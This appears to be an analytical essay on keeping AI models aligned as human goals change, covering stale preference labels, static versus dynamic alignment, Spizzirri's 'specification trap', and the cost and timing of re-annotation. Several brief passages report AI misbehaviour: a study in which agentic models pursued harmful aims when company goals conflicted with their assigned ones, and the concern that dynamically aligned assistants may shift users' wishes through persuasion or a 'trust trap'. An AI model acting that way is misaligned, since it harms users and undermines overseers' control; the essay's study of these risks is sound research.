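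$$p = \frac{0.9\,n_{\text{old}} + 0.2\,n_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{old}} + n_{\text{new}}}$$

With 900 old labels and 100 new ones, 830 of the 1,000 favour A, so the fitted preference is 83%. Lowering it to 50% takes about 1.33 new labels for every old one, because the share favouring A is 40 points above 50% among old labels and 30 points below it among new ones. Lowering it to 25%, which is still higher than people now want, takes 13 new labels for every old one.

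Training usually exaggerates the result, because the language model shifts towards the answer with the higher score instead of copying the annotators' percentages. The last column below uses the formula for the best solution to the reinforcement learning stage, with $\beta = 0.5$ and a reference model that gives A and B equally often.

| Labels | Fitted preference for A | Score gap | How often the trained model gives A |
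|---|---|---|---|
| Old only | 90% | 2.20 | 98.8% |
| 90% old, 10% new | 83% | 1.59 | 96.0% |
| Half old, half new | 55% | 0.20 | 59.9% |
| 1.33 new for each old | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| New only | 20% | −1.39 | 5.9% |

If a tenth of the data is new, the share of A answers therefore falls by less than three percentage points. Someone trying out the model would probably not notice the change.

The calculation assumes that the labels are for the same prompts and that the model isn't given the date of each label. Real datasets cover many subjects, and old labels about recipes don't conflict with new ones about anxiety. The ratio of 1.33 therefore applies only to the labels that the change affects. If a new guideline reversed the usual preference on 2% of a dataset of 300,000 labels in this way, 8,000 new labels on the same pairs would offset those 6,000, leaving the reward model with no preference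 either way. New labels on different prompts might also help, but only to the extent that the reward model generalized from them.

Deleting outdated labels works much better than adding new ones to outnumber them. The 100 new labels alone give a fitted preference for A of about 20%, with a sampling error of around four points. Including 900 old labels raises it to 83%. But it is hard to know which labels to delete. Removing every old label would discard judgments that people still agree with, and keeping too many would leave the average tilted towards A.

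A developer could instead keep all the labels and put each one's date into the prompt. The model could then learn that people preferred A in 2022 and B in 2026, and still use the old labels for subjects where opinions had not changed. This works only if the model uses the date. The models studied by Daryani and colleagues hardly did, although training on dated pairs might teach them to. In 2027 the prompt would also contain a year that appears on none of the labels, and the data would not determine whether the model should repeat the 2026 answer or continue the trend. Other methods give older labels less weight, a compromise between keeping and deleting them.

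Continuing to train the existing model on only the new labels avoids the averaging but can damage behaviour that people still want. *Beyond Static Models* describes adding a loss term that keeps the model close to its earlier versions. A strong enough term would preserve the old refusals along with everything else.

### Two readings of "what humans want"

The model may have learned something more flexible than the particular answers we have assumed so far. Suppose a customer in a café wants the soup of the day, which on Monday is tomato. Philosophers distinguish two readings of what she wants. On the *de re* reading (Latin for "about the thing"), she wants tomato soup and will still want it on Tuesday, when the board says leek. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), she wants whatever soup is on the board, so on Tuesday she wants leek.

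"Aligned with what humans want" is ambiguous in the same way. Static alignment means doing what people wanted when developers collected the data, while dynamic alignment means doing what they want now. If training produces a dynamically aligned model, that model may have learned to refuse anxious users only because the company wanted this at the time. If it then learned that the company had changed its mind, it would change its answer without new labels. This is probably the most serious objection to the third premise.

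Labels collected under one guideline can't distinguish a model that has learned "refuse mental health questions" from one that has learned "do what the company currently wants". Both give the same answer to every training prompt, so their loss is the same. To tell them apart, the training data would need cases in which the goal changes and the input includes the change. A developer could include the anxiety question twice, once with the old guideline in the prompt and the refusal marked as better, and once with the new guideline and the advice marked as better, so that a model that always refused would get one of the two wrong.

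Even a perfect score might mean only that the model follows whatever rule is in the prompt. A harder test would keep the old guideline in the prompt and add an announcement that the company has withdrawn it. A model that just follows the written rule would still refuse, while one that tries to follow the company's current wishes should not. However, a model could also pass by learning that later text overrides earlier text.

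Dynamic alignment also needs up-to-date information. A model whose last information about its users comes from 2024 will serve the wishes of 2024 until somebody tells it otherwise. Tomašev and colleagues include this delay in their mathematical model of people and their personal AI assistants. At each step, the assistant's picture of its user, $M$, moves part of the way towards the user's actual values, $V$:

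$$M(t+1) = (1-\lambda)\,M(t) + \lambda\,V(t)$$

If the user's values move at a steady speed $v$ and the assistant closes the gap at a rate $\lambda$, it ends up a constant distance $v/\lambda$ behind. For example, an assistant that closes a tenth of the gap every month ends up about ten months out of date. For a model trained on fixed labels, $\lambda$ is zero, and the gap grows for as long as the user keeps changing in the same direction.

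A model trained on fixed labels also pulls the user's values towards its own outdated picture of them. This causes value lock-in, which Tomašev and colleagues see as the main danger of static alignment. Supporters of dynamic alignment add that their approach leaves later generations free to revise today's morals, and that a model aligned with people's current wishes should accept correction more readily.

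Static alignment, however, is more predictable than dynamic alignment, and a fixed target is harder for an intruder to change. A dynamic model has to keep monitoring people to find out what they want, which takes away some of their privacy. It also needs a way to choose between conflicting wishes, for example if someone asks for help to stop gambling in January and for the odds on a race in March.

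Changing people's wishes may also be easier for a dynamic model than satisfying them. Tomašev and colleagues raise this concern and cite an experiment in which GPT-4, given basic facts about the other person, was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. They also model a "trust trap", in which people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so the two can stay in close agreement while both diverge from the society around them.

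### Do models adapt when told of a change?

Experiments from 2026 suggest that AI models often follow a changed rule when it is explicit, and less reliably when they have to work it out. *LUDIUS* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on controlling simulated household robots, and reversed the house rules in 11 episodes. For example, a rule to serve elders before children became a rule to serve children first. The prompt stated the rules in force. In some cases a model passed under both versions, which it could not have done by following a fixed habit. For instance, it used both hands when the rule required it and one hand when the rule changed. In other cases models failed under the reversed rule, but *LUDIUS* cautions that this doesn't prove they preferred the original.

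*SCENE* (2026) made the task harder by placing models in group chats where they had to learn the group's norms from other members' behaviour and disapproval. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke a norm less often after seeing more examples of people following it. The other four models, including versions of Llama and Gemma, showed no clear improvement. Models also kept some habits despite the group's norm. They complied 99% of the time in groups that wanted informal address and much less often in groups that wanted formal address. This is fairly good evidence that defaults learned in training can persist even when current signals contradict them, although it can't show whether those defaults came from human labels or ordinary text.

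A model may stay behind even when it keeps getting new evidence. *NormGym* (2026) tests how AI agents pick up a community's norms. The stronger models' stated beliefs about a norm improved quickly over the first 50 steps, then levelled off short of the correct answer, even though other agents kept penalizing the models for violations. These models learned most from their own violations, less from those of others, and almost nothing from watching others comply. A model that learns this way could easily miss a change in what people want if nobody complained to it directly.

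Developers can avoid the guesswork by giving the model written rules, which *Align on the Fly* (2023) calls externalized alignment. This approach works only as well as the rules are written. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which trains models directly from written safety policies, warns that real policies may be long, ambiguous or partly overlapping, but its experiments assume a clear policy.

On this evidence, the third premise is too strong for recent models given a clear current rule. It holds up better for habits the rule doesn't mention and for changes nobody tells the model about.

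### The Specification Trap

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) makes the more ambitious argument that even regular updates would not be enough. Spizzirri claims that no method that trains a system towards a fixed statement of human values, such as a reward model, a list of principles or a mathematical utility function, is enough for robust alignment, meaning alignment that survives new abilities and unfamiliar situations. The argument is based on three philosophical problems, which depend on changing goals to very different degrees.

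| Problem | Claim | Would it remain if nobody's goals or circumstances changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Is-ought gap | Facts about what people choose can't establish what they ought to choose | Yes |
| Value pluralism | Values such as liberty and mercy have no common scale, so no single score can rank them correctly | Yes |
| Extended frame problem | AI changes the world in ways that alter what words such as "consent" mean, so any fixed description stops fitting | Mostly no |

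The first two problems would affect an alignment method even if all its labels were new. A preference label might reflect a moral conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, and it is no easier to tell which when the label is new. Averaging labels from people with incompatible values is also no more defensible when the labels are recent.

The extended frame problem concerns change. Spizzirri's example is an assistant trained to get the user's consent before doing anything important. At first, consent means saying yes. Later, users grow emotionally attached to the assistant and say yes to things they would otherwise have refused. A yes can now reflect either free choice or attachment, and the model's original training gives it no way to tell them apart. People's final goals may not have changed, since they may have cared about unpressured choice all along.

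Spizzirri argues that the three problems are worse together, because the usual remedy for each is limited by another. Richer data on people's choices might narrow the is-ought gap, but the data will contain conflicts between values that no score can resolve. Keeping several objectives separate accommodates those conflicts, but their meaning changes as AI changes the world. A specification falls into the trap when it stops updating in response to what it governs, a condition Spizzirri calls closure.

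Developers can keep updating the labels as people's goals change. Spizzirri agrees that this is the right direction, but says that present methods replace "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", because the system works towards a fixed target between updates. As an objection about goal drift, this isn't very strong. If 2% of labels go stale each year and a developer replaces them every month, fewer than 0.2% are stale at any time, so drift causes very little error.

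A better objection is that new labels may use old concepts. Spizzirri says that retraining can't solve the extended frame problem because people express their new preferences in the old vocabulary. This seems too pessimistic, since annotators live in the changed world and companies can write new categories into their guidelines. OpenAI added signs of delusion and mania to its Model Spec, and a company could also add consent given under emotional pressure to its guidelines. There will still be a delay before anyone notices that a new category is necessary.

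Spizzirri also argues that putting new information in the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the model no longer has that information when the session ends and starts the next one with the same trained weights. This matters if the aim is for the model itself to develop better values, but less for keeping up with a rule change, because a developer can include the new rule at the start of every session.

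Spizzirri cites a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues as evidence that the danger is real. In that study, models given tools and more independence pursued harmful aims more often than ordinary tests had suggested. In some of the test scenarios, the company's goals changed and conflicted with the goal it had assigned to the model. However, the assigned goal came from the model's instructions, so the study offers little evidence about stale labels. It better supports the worry that good behaviour in training may not carry over to new settings.

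Spizzirri's alternative is an "open" system, which would revise both its target and the concepts it uses to understand that target as it continues to interact with people. Spizzirri acknowledges that no one yet knows whether such a system can be built. Its values might also drift away from human ones in ways that are hard to detect. The argument mainly concerns autonomous systems whose abilities outgrow any fixed description of what they should do. For limited tools that people monitor, Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate if developers update it frequently enough to keep the gap tolerable.

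## What re-annotation costs

Frequent updates could keep the gap between a model and its users small, if developers can afford them. The cost has at least six parts, some of which hardly depend on the size of the dataset, though critics tend to treat it as one large sum for paying people to label everything again.

| Part | What it pays for | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline and training | Writing the new rule and teaching it to annotators | A vague or complicated rule |
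| Finding affected examples | Comparing old examples with the new rule | The size of the dataset |
| New labels | Several judgments of each affected example | The number of affected examples and the skill they require |
| Quality checks | Second opinions on a sample, and repeat work on bad batches | The number of new labels and how much annotators disagree |
| New test set | Fresh labels on examples held back from training | The number of topics to test |
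| Retraining | Computing time, and testing before release | The size of the model |

Training annotators is fairly cheap. In the essay *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend who did two hours of unpaid onboarding and an hour-long webinar before his first task labelling mathematics problems for Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI. If 40 annotators, about as many as OpenAI used for InstructGPT, each spent three hours learning a new guideline at $30 an hour, the cost would be $3,600.

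Writing the guideline probably costs more, because it takes up researchers' time. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) built *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a public dataset of 166,800 preference pairs for training safer models. They needed several rounds of discussion with their annotators to agree on a list of 19 kinds of harm, and they kept updating their criteria for rejecting a question.

A new test set of 2,000 pairs with five labels each costs only $10,000 at $1 a label, regardless of the training set's size. The cost of retraining varies much more. According to Ji and colleagues, one machine with eight high-end graphics processors can train a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The largest commercial models need far more hardware, but their developers retrain them for other reasons anyway and can change the guideline in the same run, which spreads the expense.

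### An illustrative bill

The parts that grow with the dataset are easier to compare in a formula. A developer can relabel everything, or screen the dataset first and relabel only the pairs that seem to conflict with the new guideline:

$$C_{\text{full}} = F + Nkc \qquad\qquad C_{\text{screened}} = F + Ns + gNkc$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $k$ the number of labels per pair, and $c$ the price of a label. Screening one pair costs $s$, and $g$ is the share of pairs that screening flags. $F$ is the combined cost of the guideline, the training, the test set and the retraining, all of which both approaches need.

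In a hypothetical example, a dataset has 100,000 pairs, each pair needs three labels at $1 each, and a new guideline affects 10% of the pairs. Excluding $F$, relabelling everything costs $300,000. Screening every pair at $0.01 costs $1,000 and relabelling the 10,000 affected pairs costs $30,000, for a total of $31,000.

Real screening makes mistakes. It may miss some conflicts, and it may also flag pairs that the new guideline leaves alone.

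| Approach | Pairs relabelled | Cost | Stale pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel everything | 100,000 | $300,000 | 0 |
| Perfect screening | 10,000 | $31,000 | 0 |
| Screening finds 90% of conflicts | 9,000 | $28,000 | 1,000 |
| Same, but also flags 5% of unaffected pairs | 13,500 | $41,500 | 1,000 |

False alarms only cost money, and even with many of them, screening is much cheaper than full relabelling. The missed pairs matter more, especially if they are concentrated in one topic. If they are spread evenly over the affected topics, new labels on similar questions outnumber them nine to one. By the same calculation as for mixed old and new labels, a model trained on that mixture gives the old answer only about 1% of the time. But if all 1,000 missed pairs are about grief, the updated model may keep refusing grieving users while it helps anxious ones.

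The developer can estimate how many stale pairs screening missed by having people check a random sample of the 91,000 pairs it passed. With three labels each, a sample of 1,000 costs $3,000 and should contain about 11 stale pairs. That is enough for a rough estimate, but not to show which topics the other missed pairs are in.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses a language model to screen labels in two datasets of sentences translated into formal logic and pick which ones people should recheck first. The approach relies on the model rarely flagging a correct translation as wrong, and the paper advises testing this on a small calibration set before using a new model or dataset. An error in logic is also easier to define than a conflict with a rule about supportive advice.

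The wording of the new rule affects screening too. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), models labelled hateful or toxic text under definitions that didn't match the task. Narrow definitions made them under-flag by 7% to 12%, and broad ones made them over-flag by 9% to 13%. The models remained highly confident, so a developer could not have found the mistakes by looking for low-confidence answers.

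### When annotators read the guideline differently

Annotators may disagree about what the new guideline means, a problem the price of a label doesn't reflect. Buying several labels for each pair helps with only some kinds of disagreement.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, crowdworkers agreed with the researchers 83.8% of the time. If each annotator applies the guideline correctly 84% of the time and mistakes are independent, a majority of three annotators is right 93% of the time and a majority of five 97%. The second and third labels are probably worth buying, but the fourth and fifth add much less.

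Taking a majority vote over extra labels makes the result worse when most annotators make the same mistake. The new guideline for the anxiety pair asks for careful, supportive advice. Some annotators might take "careful" to mean that the answer should recommend a professional, and others that it should not suggest any technique at all. If 60% of them choose the reading that the company didn't intend, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time.

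Sen Sharma and colleagues list ambiguous guidelines, drifting interpretations and lower consistency at scale among the problems of re-annotation. The experience of Ji and colleagues supports this. In earlier work, they found that human labels were often inconsistent even after extensive training. Conscientious annotators could also easily disagree about how to apply the team's own guideline. They could leave out minor kinds of harm if others in the same exchange were much worse, and they had to consider later consequences without extrapolating too far.

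Inconsistency also makes it hard to tell what full relabelling has changed. In the illustrative dataset, suppose a fresh label on an unaffected pair matches the old one 85% of the time. Relabelling everything once would then reverse about 13,500 labels unrelated to the new guideline, compared with the 10,000 the company meant to change. The new labels may be as good as the old ones on average, but if the retrained model behaves oddly, the developer won't know whether the guideline or ordinary disagreement caused it. Having the same annotators relabel a sample under the old guideline would help separate the two, at some extra cost.

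Ji and colleagues dealt with inconsistency by inspecting the labels in three rounds. GPT-4 checked 20% of the labelled data and accepted a batch if at least 80% of the labels passed. A human quality team then sampled 10%, and the researchers checked a further 5% to 10%, both using a standard of 85%. Batches that failed GPT-4's inspection went back to the annotators in full. If one batch in five failed each time, annotators would do 25% more labelling than the size of the dataset suggests.

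The human inspectors became the project's main bottleneck. Each had to communicate frequently with the researchers, so hiring more would have placed a heavy burden on the research team, and the team switched to GPT-4 for the first round. A company with a new guideline would probably have the same problem, since at first only the few people who wrote it would know exactly what they meant, and every annotator it hired would need their help.

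GPT-4 also proposed a label for each example, with its reasoning, before a human decided. This saved reading time, but the crowdworkers could see GPT-4's suggestions, so their reported 82.3% agreement with it is hard to interpret. If the guidelines changed and a model misinterpreted them, its suggestions could lead the whole team to make the same mistake.

### What labels cost

Ji and colleagues paid 28 full-time annotators an estimated $8.02 to $9.07 an hour, more than twice the local minimum wage, so a 40-hour week for the whole team cost about $9,000 to $10,200.

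The total cost of annotating the dataset isn't reported, but it can be roughly estimated. Annotators had to rate each answer on several qualities, mark any harm and its severity, and say which answer was better and which was safer. If this took five minutes per pair, which is a guess, one pass over all 166,800 pairs would take 13,900 hours and cost between $111,000 and $126,000. Inspection, management and second opinions would add to this cost.

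Experts cost much more. The platform that employed circe's friend advertised $50 an hour, but half of his assigned tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25 an hour. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve every problem. If reviewing a problem takes as long as writing one, a third of the wages go to reviewers. Workers also earn nothing for a problem that the model solves too quickly. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruitment guide, gives a pay range from $15 an hour for beginners to more than $500 for specialists.

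The next table repeats the illustrative bill at expert prices, assuming that an expert takes half an hour over each label.

| Kind of label | Price per label | Relabel all 100,000 pairs | Screen, then relabel 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judgment | $1 | $300,000 | $31,000 |
| Expert at $50 an hour | $25 | $7.5 million | $751,000 |
| Specialist at $500 an hour | $250 | $75 million | $7.5 million |

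Relabelling a tenth of the dataset with specialists costs 25 times as much as relabelling all of it at the ordinary price, so the skill a label requires can affect the cost more than the number of labels does.

### Is full re-annotation "economically prohibitive"?

Large AI companies already spend far more than most of these sums on human data. Lu puts the figure at roughly $1 billion a year for each major laboratory, citing *TIME* magazine. Another recruitment guide, *Data Annotator Recruiting for AI Labs*, gives the same figure but attributes it to "TIME via micro1". Because micro1 sells such data, the figure may have started as a seller's estimate.

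The revenues of the companies that supply the data suggest that the figure is at least the right order of magnitude. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to judge the work of AI models, and its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language article, cites a report in The Information that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. *Feeding the machine* gives reported annual revenues of more than $1 billion for Surge, another supplier, and $870 million for Scale AI.

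Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. At that rate, it pays out $300,000, the cost of full relabelling in the illustrative example, in less than two hours.

Relabelling is harder to afford on a smaller budget. The six largest Chinese laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with American labelling companies, an average of $83 million each, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. A dataset 100 times larger than the illustrative one would cost $30 million to relabel in full, which is 3% of a $1 billion budget but more than a third of an $83 million one. A university group or a small company may be unable to afford even $300,000.

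These budgets also don't include spare money for relabelling. They cover new tasks, evaluations and training environments as well as preference labels, and none of the reports gives separate amounts. Experts who rejudge old answers have less time for new ones, so a laboratory that can afford full re-annotation may still have better uses for the money.

In a preprint, Sen Sharma and colleagues call re-annotation "economically prohibitive" and describe the original data collection as a "multi-million-dollar" effort. They tested their method on part of PKU-SafeRLHF and compared its cost with re-annotating more than 70,000 examples. At an illustrative $3 per pair, relabelling 70,000 pairs would cost $210,000, which is expensive for many developers but hardly prohibitive for the companies whose models have the most users. Still, Ji and colleagues call purely human labelling "extremely time-consuming,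 costly, and difficult to scale", so the concern about cost has some basis in experience.

The claim seems about right for small developers and for data that only specialists can judge, especially if the rules change several times a year. It is too strong for ordinary preference labels at a large laboratory. The abstract of the version that Sen Sharma and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference drops the phrase and stresses ambiguity and inconsistency instead, although a summary for general readers still calls relabelling slow and costly. The newer argument is better because spending more on labels doesn't make a vague guideline clear.

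### Do more capable models need more labels?

Part of the fifth premise is that the burden of re-annotation grows as models need more data. Recent sales figures seem to support this. Outlook Business reports that Mercor's annual revenue rate doubled in four months in 2026, from $1 billion to $2 billion. Revenue at its competitor Handshake rose from an annual rate of about $550 million in January to nearly $1 billion within months, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI가 일자리 뺏는다더니…의사·변호사 몸값 더 뛰었다, 왜?*. The same article describes a shift in demand from simple labelling to legal review, medical reasoning and doctoral-level science. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), claims that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable.

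Foody sells that knowledge, so his claim needs independent support, and the sales figures provide only a little. If a developer replaces a $15-an-hour annotator with a $150-an-hour doctor for the same number of hours, spending rises tenfold. Some of Mercor's growth also came from businesses that had begun to develop their own models, which adds buyers but not necessarily labels per model. Showing that larger models need more labels would require training models of different sizes to the same standard and counting the labels each one needed.

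Even if the total is rising, much of the new expert work covers tasks that earlier models couldn't do. The resulting labels increase the future cost of re-annotation only if a change in goals could reverse them. For example, a label that records whether a proof is correct should stay valid under almost any guideline.

Developers are finding ways to use fewer human labels. Bhatia and colleagues note that models generate many of the responses in widely used preference datasets, and that an existing reward model often scores them. They warn that such data may not capture the diversity of human values. For some tasks, a program can check the result instead of a person. Some researchers expect simulated software environments, in which a model learns by completing tasks, to replace human feedback in some areas. Mercor announced in July 2026 that it was buying Deeptune, which designs such environments.

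Even when answers can be checked, people may still need to correct the reasoning. Each problem that circe's friend wrote had a single final answer, but the model typically needed three or four human corrections before all its reasoning was right.

Automatic checks work best where goals are least likely to change. A program can test whether code runs, and the test will still be valid after a company changes its approach to mental health. It can't test whether an answer to an anxious user is supportive enough. Automatic checks may therefore greatly reduce the number of human labels needed without much reducing the number that become outdated when goals change.

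There is also some evidence that a small set of examples can change a model's stance. In the WildChat experiment by Bhatia and colleagues, the small Llama model's shift towards neutrality was nearly complete about a quarter of the way through the first of three passes over the data. A much smaller dataset might have had the same effect, but they didn't test this. Their models also had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest models.

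### Which data would have to be redone

Because supervised fine-tuning set most of the models' stances in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, developers should often redo the demonstration answers before the preference pairs. On the topics studied, 72.3% of the sampled WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. The people who built these datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, so a developer who looked for outdated values only in data labelled "safety" would miss examples like these.

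Most standard preference pairs would be a poor use of the relabelling budget. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two responses in a pair differed mainly in length, tone or writing style, both in UltraFeedback, a popular collection of AI-scored pairs, and in Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data. Relabelling such pairs after a change in values would mostly produce the old label or an arbitrary choice. If both answers to an anxious user are refusals and the new guideline requires a different answer, relabelling the pair cannot supply it. Screening could set such pairs aside.

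Making new pairs of clearly contrasting responses can be cheap. Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. They knew which response was which, so they needed no annotators to label the pairs and checked only 100 by hand. Even with three human labels per pair at $1 each, labeling the whole set would have cost about $28,000.

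Whether the new pairs change the model depends partly on the training method. Bhatia and colleagues trained a small Llama model with responses supporting immigration marked as better, then repeated the experiment with the labels reversed. Under PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, the model's support for immigration stayed the same in the first case and fell by only two percentage points in the second. DPO strengthened the stance the model already favoured after fine-tuning, but moved it only part of the way towards the opposite one. SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, produced smaller shifts than DPO.

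Bhatia and colleagues attribute the weak effect of PPO mainly to the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, and a smaller penalty did allow larger changes. DPO also keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version. A company could therefore pay for perfect new preference labels and see little change, because both methods keep the model close to what it learned from outdated demonstrations.

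Replacing the demonstrations may not cost much. If a new guideline affected a tenth of the roughly 13,000 prompts in InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning, and a person needed 20 minutes to write each new answer at $30 an hour, the new answers would cost about $13,000. A model could also draft the answers for people to check, since models wrote the answers in WildChat and Alpaca. The developer would then have to repeat preference training on the new fine-tuned model, even if few of the preference labels had changed.

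These priorities are less certain for rules about when to refuse, because Bhatia and colleagues measured stances on contested topics. However, they cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as evidence that supervised fine-tuning is also important for safety behaviour.

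## Whether re-annotation can keep pace

A developer that can afford one round of re-annotation may still fall behind if goals change faster than it re-annotates. Whether it keeps pace depends on how fast goals change, the time between rounds, and the pipeline lag, which is the time from collecting new labels to releasing a model trained on them.

### The gap between rounds

The following calculation is illustrative, not a published result. Suppose labels go stale at a steady drift rate $v$, each annotation round corrects every stale label, and the model follows its labels exactly. Let $T$ be the interval between rounds and $L$ the pipeline lag, both in years. The gap is the share of the model's labels that people would now reverse.

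On the day of release the labels are already $L$ years old, so the gap is $vL$. The next model comes out $T$ years later, and by then the old labels have reached an age of $L+T$. The gap grows in a straight line in between:

$$\text{smallest gap} = vL, \qquad \text{largest gap} = v(L+T), \qquad \text{average gap} = v\left(L+\tfrac{T}{2}\right)$$

The table uses a drift rate of 4% a year.

| Rounds | Pipeline lag | Smallest gap | Largest gap | Average gap |
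|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 3 months | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Quarterly | 3 months | 1% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Monthly | 3 months | 1% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Yearly | 1 month | 0.3% | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| Quarterly | 1 month | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

With a three-month lag, no schedule keeps the released model less than 1% out of date, because that much drift happens while the developer is preparing the model. Quarterly rounds with a one-month lag do better than monthly rounds with a three-month lag, and the developer pays for only a third as many. Even if drift is only 2% a year, monthly rounds with a three-month lag leave the released model 0.5% to 0.7% out of date.

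Three months is a plausible lag for full relabelling. If each pair takes five minutes, as guessed earlier, Ji and colleagues' 28 annotators would need about 12 weeks for one pass over PKU-SafeRLHF, not counting inspection or training. Screening that sent them only a tenth of the pairs would cut this to little more than a week and also reduce the cost.

Monthly rounds with a three-month lag also require the developer to work on several rounds at once. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated a system that could not do this. Retraining took 520 steps from start to release but was scheduled every 500. Each retraining was still running when the next was due, so the system skipped every second one and carried out only about 10 of the 20 in its budget. A developer with the same restriction can't make $T$ shorter than $L$, so its gap peaks at $2vL$ or more.

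### The best interval

Suppose each round costs $C$, and the harm from an outdated model is worth $h$ a year for each unit of gap. The yearly total is

$$\frac{C}{T} + hv\left(L+\frac{T}{2}\right)$$

Longer intervals save money on rounds but let the labels age. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to $T$ is zero:

$$-\frac{C}{T^2} + \frac{hv}{2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{hv}}$$

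Ford W. Harris derived the same kind of square-root rule in 1913 for businesses deciding how much stock to order at a time. At the best interval, the developer spends as much on annotation rounds as it loses from labels ageing between them. The formula does not include the lag, so a slow pipeline is not a reason to relabel more often.

For example, suppose a round costs $200,000 and each percentage point of gap causes $100,000 of harm a year, so $h$ is $10 million. The lag is three months.

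| | Drift of 4% a year | Drift of 16% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval | 12 months | 6 months |
| Yearly spending on rounds | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Yearly harm from ageing between rounds | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Yearly harm from the lag | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Average gap | 3% | 8% |

When drift is four times as fast, the yearly cost of re-annotation rounds only doubles, partly because the developer does better to accept a larger gap than to pay for four times as many rounds. No amount of spending could keep the average gap at 3%, because the lag alone now accounts for 4%.

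The formula assumes that every round costs the same. With screening, part of the cost rises in proportion to drift, because it depends on the number of stale pairs. For a set of 100,000 pairs, at $3 per stale pair, that part would be $12,000 a year at 4% drift and $48,000 at 16%, which is small next to the other costs in this example.

The hardest number to find is $h$. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, study the same trade-off between a "staleness cost" and a retraining cost, and let the system's operator set the exchange rate. In their example, an operator treats five seconds of computing as worth 150 wrong predictions. A company would similarly have to decide how much money it would spend to avoid one unhelpful refusal.

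Mahadevan and Mathioudakis also count staleness only on the questions that users ask. In their example, a property firm whose customers want prices for mansions gains little from retraining if only the prices of studio apartments have changed. Similarly, a stale label does little harm if it concerns a subject that users rarely raise. A developer that can run rounds separately for each topic could therefore set a different interval for each. A topic where drift is four times as fast, or where each stale label does four times the harm, should get twice as many rounds.

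In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) derive a limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile. With twelve monthly decisions, the limit is zero if retraining costs more than 121 times the most that data one month fresher could save in a month. They also point out that decision-makers usually have only a few past models to learn from and don't know how large the next change will be. The best interval depends on $v$, so a developer in this position can only estimate that interval.

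### Learning from a continuing supply of labels

The interval formula assumes that each round of annotation gives a complete and accurate reading of what people want. But a model has to infer this from a limited number of labels. The newest labels alone may be too few to learn from, and adding older ones means including some that are out of date.

Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, review a mathematical theory of this problem. Roughly, a learner can keep its error rate at $\epsilon$ only if the drift between one labelled example and the next is no more than about $\epsilon^2/d$, where $d$ measures how complicated a rule the learner can represent. If goals drift at $v$ a year and $n$ labels arrive each year, the drift per label is $v/n$, so the learner needs about

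$$n \approx \frac{v\,d}{\epsilon^2}$$

labels a year, up to a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and twice the drift takes twice as many. If drift never slows down, the error rate can't fall to zero, though it may still be low.

The number of labels grows with $d$, so the theory gives some support to the claim that more capable models make re-annotation more burdensome. The support is weak because the theory covers the worst possible pattern of drift, and because results of this kind usually greatly overstate how many examples a large neural network needs.

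In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) study a related problem in which a system repeatedly compares two options, the form that most preference labels take, while people's preferences shift at unknown times. They prove that under two common assumptions about preferences, no method can always achieve the best rate of adaptation they aim for. The rate is achievable under a stricter condition. Roughly, if people prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C by at least the larger of those two margins and at most their sum. The Bradley-Terry model, which standard training assumes, meets this condition, so the difficulty arises only when real choices depart from the model.

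Dasari compared models that change only when retrained with models that also adjust slightly after every example. The study covers 3,933 runs on artificial data, network intrusion records and loan defaults. The table shows accuracy on the artificial data after the correct answers began to change.

| | Never retrained | Retrained on a schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed between retrainings | 50.5% | 65.8% |
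| Adjusted after every example | 77.4% | 77.1% |

The retraining schedule hardly mattered for the models that adjusted continuously. This is encouraging for frequent small updates, but Dasari's models were simple linear classifiers that received the correct answer immediately after each prediction. A chatbot developer has to pay annotators for feedback instead, and that expense makes frequent updates difficult.

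### Assistants that update continuously

Personal assistants can avoid some of this expense by learning from their own users. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind model this case by representing values as points in a 60-dimensional space.

| Symbol | Meaning | Usual setting |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | The values that would serve people best in current conditions | Moves 0.002 per step |
| $V$ | The user's values | |
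| $M$ | The assistant's picture of the user's values | |
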